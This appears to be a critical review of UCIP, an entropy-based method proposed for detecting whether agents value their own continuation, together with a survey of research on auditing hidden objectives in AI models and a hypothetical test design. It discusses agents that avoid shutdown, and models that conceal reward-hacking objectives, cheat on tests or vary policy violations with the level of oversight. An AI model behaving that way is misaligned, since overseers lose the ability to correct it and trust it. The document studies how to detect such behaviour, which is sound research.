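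A more likely explanation is that the approximation discards the thermal uncertainty and treats each unit as if it were in a pure state. A product of pure states has zero entropy, whatever the biases are. Altman attributes the collapse to a computational limit of his implementation and says it isn't evidence against his hypothesis. He is right about the second point, but the published model has no such limit because it never requires the large density matrix.

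### The classical baselines

Altman argues for the QBM partly by comparing it with ordinary models, which he says fail to reproduce the effect. He ran two sets of comparisons. The first reports accuracy, AUC and the gap Δ, and he adds two more models to it in the repository. The second reports only the gap, computed from a different quantity for each model.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Δ, first set | Δ, second set | Quantity compared in the second set |
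|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QBM | 100% | 1.0 | 0.381 | 0.241 | reduced-state entropy |
| RBM | 50% | 0.000 | −0.083 | −0.052 | mean hidden activation |
| Autoencoder | 71.7% | 0.646 | 0.001 | −0.001 | mean bottleneck activation |
| Variational autoencoder | 63.3% | 0.613 | −0.007 | −0.018 | mean latent value |
| Principal component analysis | 50.0% | 0.471 | −0.024 | −0.760 | mean projection |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a small set of internal variables. In a variational autoencoder, those variables are random.

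The RBM's AUC of 0.000 means that every instrumental record scored above every terminal record. If the score carried no information about the agents, the AUC would be close to 0.5. The accuracies of 71.7 and 63.3 per cent match 43 and 38 correct answers out of 60, which suggests that the comparison used 30 records of each kind. In that case, all 900 pairs of a terminal and an instrumental record were in reverse order. Treating low scores as terminal and high scores as instrumental would give an AUC of 1.0, as good as the QBM's.

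The accuracy of 50 per cent fits this interpretation. If all the scores are in reverse order, a rule that labels high scores as terminal does best with its threshold above or below all of them. Every record then gets the same label, and half the labels are right.

Altman could fairly reply that his hypothesis predicts higher entropy for terminal agents, so the RBM's perfect result in the wrong direction doesn't support it. But he also uses the baselines to argue that the QBM captures something that classical models miss, and the RBM clearly did capture the difference between the agents.

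The second set of comparisons is also inconclusive, because it compares the QBM's entropy with other models' average activations. An average can stay the same while the entropy changes a lot. If two hidden units are on with probability 0.5 each for one agent, and with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for another, the mean activation is 0.5 for both agents, but the entropy is 1.386 nats for the first and 0.650 nats for the second.

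The sign of an activation gap may also be arbitrary. We can swap the on and off states of a hidden unit in an RBM and adjust its weights and biases to match, without changing the model's distribution over the data. This reverses the unit's contribution to the activation gap but doesn't change its entropy. In principal component analysis (PCA), the direction of each component is likewise set by convention, and reversing every component would turn the gap of −0.760 into +0.760. The size of this gap can't be compared with the QBM's 0.241 because the two are measured in different units, but the negative gap is not evidence that PCA failed to separate the agents.

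Another problem is that the autoencoder's bottleneck has eight variables, the same number as the QBM's hidden layer, but its input has only seven. The network therefore doesn't have to compress anything, and its internal variables could be a rearranged copy of the observations.

Altman also turned the records into text and passed them through DistilGPT2, a small language model, without further training. The gap in average activation was −0.011. He calls this a limited null result, which is reasonable because positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average over all of a model's coordinates.

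A fairer baseline would give the RBM the same measurement as the QBM. This would mean computing, for each observation, the probability p that each of the first four hidden units is on, then adding up the units' entropies, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The comparison should also include a much simpler baseline that uses no hidden units, such as each agent's average reward or average closeness to the goal. If such an average separates the agents perfectly, the QBM's AUC of 1.0 is no improvement over it.

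### Five values of the same gap

The published results include several measurements of the gap on the 10 × 10 grid:

| Run | Δ |
|---|---|
| Main result, 30 records of each kind | 0.381 |
| Rerun for the permutation test, nominally with the same settings | 0.577 |
| Second baseline comparison, 100 records of each kind | 0.241 |
| Test of different numbers of hidden units, result for eight | 0.0375 |
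| Test of different grid sizes, result for 10 × 10 | 0.863 |

All five values are positive, which is some evidence that the direction of the gap is stable in this environment, but the largest is 23 times the smallest. Altman acknowledges that the permutation rerun does not match the main result and says he uses it only to support the claim of statistical significance. Still, a significance test on a run with a gap of 0.577 provides little information about how precise the value 0.381 is.

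Some of the variation has known causes. The QBM trained for 30 passes through the data in the run with a gap of 0.0375, and for 50 in the main experiment. Altman names the amount of training and the number of records as confounds. But if 20 more passes could account for much of a tenfold increase in the gap, the gap depends on the QBM's training as well as on the agents.

This instability also affects the threshold. In the run with eight hidden units and 30 passes, the terminal agents had a mean entropy of 1.9554 nats, just below the gate's threshold of 1.9657, so an average terminal agent would have failed the first test. By the formula, the two kinds of agent in that run differed about as much as units with total biases of 0.517 and 0.546.

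Altman also warns in the repository that running the notebooks outside the fixed configuration may reproduce the general pattern but not every number. Determining the size of the gap would require repeating the whole experiment with many random seeds, using new records and new starting weights each time, and reporting the spread.

### The correlation of 0.934

Altman regards another experiment as his strongest quantitative evidence. He built agents whose objective gives continuation a weight α between 0 and 1, and measured the entropy at 11 values of α with 20 records each. The correlation between α and the mean entropy was 0.934. He concludes that UCIP measures degrees of continuation interest and doesn't just sort agents into two classes. However, the mean entropy does not rise at every step.

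This correlation was calculated from 11 averages. The published spreads around those averages imply a correlation of only about 0.26 across the individual records, so the weight α would account for about 7 per cent of the variation in entropy.

If the scatter is roughly Gaussian, then when we compare two records from the sweep, the one with the greater weight on continuation will have the higher entropy only about 58 per cent of the time. If the trend is also linear, entropy would separate records at α = 0 from those at α = 1 with an AUC of about 0.73.

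That is well below the AUC of 1.0 in the main experiment. The agents in the sweep may differ from the two original designs in ways unrelated to α. If so, those differences could explain the perfect separation. Publishing the entropy of all 220 records and testing the extremes of the sweep against each other would help show whether they do.

### How far the claims go

Altman says the result applies only to small grids with known objectives, and that the failed control tests rule out any use in deployment. He also lists conditions a deployed version would have to meet, including at least 100 records of each kind, and says his main experiment does not meet them.

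The term "entanglement" doesn't fit a state that factorises for every observation, even as what Altman calls operational shorthand. "Total entropy of four independent hidden units" would be a more accurate name for the measurement.

The measurement might still be useful under that name. A detector can work without measuring coupling, and the entropy did separate the two agent designs in the main experiment. But Altman's explanation fails. He argued that a terminal goal couples the internal variables and so raises the entropy. Under his formulas, nothing can couple the hidden units at a given observation, so the higher entropy of terminal agents can't be evidence of such coupling.

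Altman proposes extending UCIP to AI welfare, the question of whether a system has interests that matter morally. He points out that current welfare assessments depend on what a model says or does, so they may not distinguish a model trained to express concern about its own welfare from one that really has such interests. He hopes UCIP could supply a criterion "that does not rely on testimony".

Altman makes the proposal conditional. The entropy gap would first have to correlate with independent signs of welfare, such as activation patterns found by interpretability research, differences in how systems respond to shutdown, or agreement across different architectures. Altman lists this validation as future work. One version of the paper leaves the question of inner experience outside its scope, while another calls the link to morally relevant states an open empirical question. Both versions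 report the same main results.

UCIP still relies on behaviour, although it avoids asking a system about itself. Its input is a record of where an agent went, what it did and what it received, and the trained QBM turns this record into a score. If training can change what a system says about its welfare, it can also change what the system does and therefore its score. The high false-positive rates on the mimicry agents show that this matters in practice.

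### What a replication should check first

The repository contains stored results and the code for the agents, the QBM and the baselines. Altman estimates that each experiment takes two to five minutes on an ordinary processor. The repository also has functions for mutual information and the partial trace, so it would be easy to test the recalculation by computing S(A) + S(B) − S(AB) from the density matrix of the hidden units for a single observation.

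If the result is zero apart from rounding errors, the code matches the published formulas and the entropy gap does not measure coupling. If it is clearly above zero, the code contains connections between hidden units that the published Hamiltonian omits. Altman would then need to correct the formula, and the comparison between terminal and instrumental agents would need to be repeated with mutual information instead of reduced-state entropy.

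A few web searches in October 2026 found no outside replication or published critique of UCIP. The searches did not cover forums or papers that cite UCIP, so some discussion may exist.

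## What a test for goals would have to show

Even a successful replication of UCIP would leave a more basic problem unsolved, because UCIP's score depends only on recorded behaviour. Suppose there are two agents, and every possible record of observations, actions and rewards is as probable for one agent as for the other. Let T be any number we compute from a record, such as the average distance to the goal or the entropy of a trained Boltzmann machine. The probability that T takes a given value is the total probability of the records that produce that value, so it is the same for both agents. We therefore cannot use T to tell the agents apart, however many records we collect.

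If T separates the agents, their behaviour must have differed. A classifier that reads the raw records could do at least as well, because it could compute T itself. If the two agents are equally common and produce a given record with probabilities p and q, the best possible accuracy from one record is ½ + ¼ Σ|p − q|, summed over all possible records. A good statistic may still make an existing difference easier to find in a small sample.

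Altman motivates UCIP with the case where terminal and instrumental agents produce indistinguishable trajectories, but in that case the entropy gap would have to be zero. UCIP could still be useful if the agents behave differently in ways that an observer overlooks.

Under his two formulas, an instrumental agent and a terminal agent can have the same best policies, as in the motivating case. Suppose the instrumental agent runs a weather station, takes one reading at every step while it is alive, and earns one point per reading. Its expected discounted reward then equals the expected discounted number of steps at which it is alive, which is what the terminal agent maximises.

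*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. One such change, potential shaping, assigns a value Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose an agent receives 1 for every step after which it is still on and 0 for shutdown, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If Φ is 10 while the agent is on and 0 once it is off, the new reward is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for staying on and −10 for shutdown. An agent that gains from every step of operation therefore has the same best policies as one that gains nothing from operating but receives a single large penalty for shutdown. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything we compute from ambiguous data inherits the ambiguity.

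Observing an agent in new situations can reveal more about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, if the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

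Without such experiments, even unlimited records from one environment may not be enough to predict behaviour in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows that they work 40 and 60 per cent of the time. It then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit all the original data, but one predicts success rates of 20 and 80 per cent for these patients, and the other predicts 80 and 40. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI uses cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

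### Measuring the agent itself

Measuring an agent's own hidden units avoids the limit on behavioural statistics, because networks with identical outputs can differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network computes a pixel's colour from its coordinates, so we can display everything a hidden unit does as an image. Networks from an open-ended evolutionary search kept different aspects of the picture largely separate. Networks trained in the ordinary way split single concepts into pieces and mixed them with others. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled" representation, using "entangled" in its interpretability sense.

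However, the difference between these networks came from how they developed, not from different goals. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes the poor separation in ordinary networks to the fact that few of the representations that solve a task are well separated. Two agents with the same goal could therefore have very different coupling if their training procedures differed.

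A coupling value also does not identify an agent's goal. Suppose unit A is on in half of all situations, and unit B copies A in agents whose goal is to avoid being shut down but takes the opposite value in agents whose goal is to finish their deliveries. The mutual information between A and B is 0.693 nats for both goals. Other agents could represent the same two goals with a single unit C, which is always on for one goal and always off for the other. C's value identifies the goal, but it never varies within an agent, so C's mutual information with every other unit is zero.

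An agent's goal is usually the same in every situation, so any coupling measure can reflect it only indirectly, if the goal makes other variables change together. Shared inputs can also make those variables change together.

### Designing the test

The experimenters need to know the agents' goals. The obvious way is to train two sets of agents with different rewards, but those rewards must sometimes favor different actions during training. Otherwise both sets receive the same training pressure, and there is little reason to think they learned different goals. The experimenters should then measure the agents in situations where both sets act alike.

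Training may not work as intended, so its results need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 published models with planted behaviours against criteria set in advance. Only seven met the criteria, which required a model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did.

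Researchers can also match models' behaviour in practice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless habits in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a model showed the habit equally often, to within six percentage points. They also gave the models' ordinary outputs to a language model that had not been told about the habits, and excluded a group of models whose habit it could often guess.

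The experimenters should measure the agents' own hidden units and give every agent the same inputs, because coupling depends on the inputs. For example, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a language model through training by recording its activations while it assesses a fixed set of solutions, so that the measurement does not simply detect what the model chose to do.

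Before looking at the test agents, the experimenters should fix the partition, the measure, the bias correction, the threshold and the expected direction of the difference. They can use a separate group of pilot agents to make these choices. The plan should also include the shuffles and random networks described earlier.

Coupling then has to outperform simpler baselines. One should use only the raw inputs and actions, and another the average activity of the units. A third is a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activations. It could predict the time left before shutdown, for example, and its accuracy would give one score per agent. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) scores a probe by its improvement over always guessing the most common answer, divided by the largest improvement possible. If that guess is right 70 per cent of the time and the probe 85 per cent, the score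 is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that high probe accuracy does not show that the network uses the information, and compares its probes with classifiers given only the text and other observable data.

The test should cover many separately trained agents and at least one new environment, with the threshold unchanged. The experimenters should then change the goal, for example by retraining some terminal agents with the instrumental reward, and check whether the coupling moves in the predicted direction. Other terminal agents should receive the same amount of extra training with their old reward, to show the effect of retraining alone. The experimenters could also break the coupling directly, by replacing the activations in group A with those from a similar situation, and check whether the agent acts on a different goal. A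 random change of the same size is a suitable control, and *When Does Reward Teach State?* uses one when it edits an agent's activations.

Finally, the experimenters should state which results would refute the claim. Altman names a gap of zero under controlled conditions. The claim should also be rejected if average activity explains the whole gap, or if the gap changes sign in a new environment.

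### A hypothetical example

All numbers in this example are invented. Experimenters train 40 networks to control warehouse robots, each from a different random start. Twenty networks receive a reward for every step they stay in operation, and the other 20 receive one for every delivery. During training, a second robot is sometimes ready to take over, and deliveries would go faster if the first robot shut down. The networks rewarded for deliveries learn to accept shutdown in this case, while the others learn to avoid it.

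The measurement uses 3,000 fixed situations without a second robot, in which the two kinds of agent avoid the off switch 95 and 96 per cent of the time. In each network, the experimenters use ablation to find four binary units that affect shutdown avoidance (group A) and four that affect the choice of route (group B). Results from pilot agents suggest that mutual information above 0.15 nats between the two groups, after correction for bias, indicates a terminal goal.

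| Check | Requirement, fixed in advance | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier identifies the goal from actions in the test situations | at most 25 of 40 agents | 21 |
| Coupling identifies the goal | at least 30 of 40 | 34 |
| The best simple baseline from inside the network identifies the goal | at least 5 fewer than coupling | 27 |
| Coupling identifies the goal in a new building | at least 30 of 40 | 31 |
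| Coupling falls below the threshold after terminal agents retrain for deliveries | at least 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Coupling falls below the threshold after terminal agents retrain on their old reward | at most 2 of 10 | 1 |
| Terminal agents accept shutdown when we break the coupling and a second robot is ready | at least 7 of 10 | 2 |

Guessing would identify 30 or more of the 40 goals only about once in 900 attempts. These results would support the claim that the goal affects the coupling in this type of network. But breaking the coupling rarely changes what the agents do, so the coupling would be a sign of the goal and not part of how the agents pursue it.

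A different result in either comparison can change the conclusion. If average activity identified 33 goals, measuring the coupling would add almost nothing. If the coupling also fell in seven of the ten agents retrained on their old reward, the drop could be due to retraining rather than the new goal.

Even the successful result would not justify using the measure on its own. Suppose the 34 correct answers cover 17 of the 20 terminal agents and 17 of the 20 instrumental ones, and only one agent in a hundred outside the experiment has a terminal goal. At the same error rates, among 10,000 such agents, the measure would flag 85 of the 100 that have terminal goals and 1,485 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 5 per cent of the flagged agents would have a terminal goal.

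### Methods tested on known objectives and plans

Researchers have tested other methods on models in which they planted an objective or behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. This is a success on a real objective, but the test covered only one model and four teams, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer.

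AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator and uses 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models. Some behaviours resemble goals, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached, while others are habits, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The investigator makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It has another language model write many varied openings and shows the investigator how the target model continues them, without using the target's activations. Tools that use activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

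Sheshadri and colleagues also found that evidence does not always lead to the right conclusion. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator did not work out what the model was doing. A coupling value would help even less, because it does not indicate any topic.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much access to a model's internals helps predict its decisions. They trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that depend on one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the decision is whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts include the level of oversight. An AI predictor saw ten decisions by each model and predicted others, with or without the output of one interpretability tool.

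When the models explained their rules honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tools mostly detected which facts were present rather than which ones determined the decision.

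They also prove a limit on the benefit of any tool. Let D be the decisions seen so far, V the model's explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it, and W the output of the tool. The best achievable accuracy can improve by at most

√(½ I(Y;W | D,V,X))

where the mutual information is what W adds about Y once we know the rest. An improvement of five percentage points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats. If W is a calculation from D alone, as UCIP's entropy is a calculation from the recorded trajectory, the mutual information and the possible improvement are both zero.

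*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether results on planted behaviours apply to behaviours that arise naturally. Szablewski and colleagues found that how easily four interpretability methods could detect a habit depended strongly on the training method, even though their 61 models showed each habit about equally often. Habits were often harder to detect when they were part of the model's normal training instead of added at the end. A coupling threshold could fail in the same way if all the agents used to set it came from one training procedure.

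Research on reinforcement-learning agents has provided stronger evidence about mechanisms, but that evidence concerns plans rather than goals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes to predict where the agent would move and which way it would push each box. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the board, so the agent had already computed much of this information.

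Bush and colleagues then added the probes' vectors to the activations to try to make the agent choose a longer route than it normally would. Depending on the layer, this made the agent walk the longer way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. It made the agent push a box the longer way in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors. The levels were handmade for this test, and the results for random vectors varied widely.

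*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also finds that such an agent represents a plan that affects its actions. But it reports very limited evidence that the agent searches among alternatives, whereas Bush and colleagues interpret their agent's planning as a search from both the boxes and the targets. Finding a plan does not establish why the agent follows it. A robot that values staying on for its own sake could plan the same route around an off switch as one that values staying on only as a means to another goal.

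Probes have been less accurate for the subgoals an agent pursues on the way to a larger goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes on a transformer's activations predicted subgoals in a grid world about 50 per cent of the time in later layers and 30 per cent in earlier ones.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that had to discover which of two hidden rules assigned shapes to buckets. They looked for features that matched the chosen shape or bucket. At least one selected feature was active in 89 per cent of the decisions where its concept applied, but the concept applied in only 62 per cent of the decisions where any was active. They did not test whether changing the features changed the agent's choices.

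| Source | What the researchers knew | What the method recovered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One hidden objective | Three of four teams found it | One model |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 models | 58.0% success with the best tool, 35.5% with chat alone | Ten guesses per run; behaviours planted by narrow training |
| Zhong and colleagues | Decision rules in 720 models | Accuracy 3 to 5 points higher with gradients | Simple rules in a model with two billion parameters |
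| Szablewski and colleagues | Three habits in 61 models | Detection varied with the training method | Harmless habits in models with about one billion parameters |
| Bush and colleagues | The agent's later moves | Plans that could redirect the agent in 56 to 99% of attempts | Plans, not goals; mostly one game |
| Tan and colleagues | Two hidden rules | Features for the chosen shapes and buckets | No intervention |

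### Evidence for a claim about welfare

Altman proposes using the entropy gap in welfare assessments, but that would require more than a successful test for goals. The terminal agents in his grid world are built to value continuation, yet few people would say that switching them off harms them. If they have no welfare, every one that UCIP detects is a false positive for welfare, even when UCIP identifies its goal correctly.

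Altman asks for a signature that appears only in systems with morally relevant interests in continuing. Testing whether the entropy gap is such a signature requires examples of systems with and without these interests, chosen on grounds other than the gap itself. Both groups should include systems that act to stay in operation, since otherwise the measure could distinguish the groups by detecting that goal alone. No AI system is agreed to have such interests. Animals might provide positive cases, but they differ from software in so many ways that a difference in coupling would be hard to interpret.

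Evidence used to validate the measure should also come from a different source than the score. Altman suggests comparing the gap with how systems respond to shutdown, but UCIP's score already comes from behaviour, so the two could agree because they reflect the same actions. Activations inside the system would be more independent. Altman cites an Anthropic finding that features associated with anxiety and frustration were active in one of its models before it produced its output. This suggests the features are not just a reaction to the text, but it does not show that the model feels anything.

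A low score on a measure of continuation would not rule out welfare either, because a being could suffer without valuing its own continuation.
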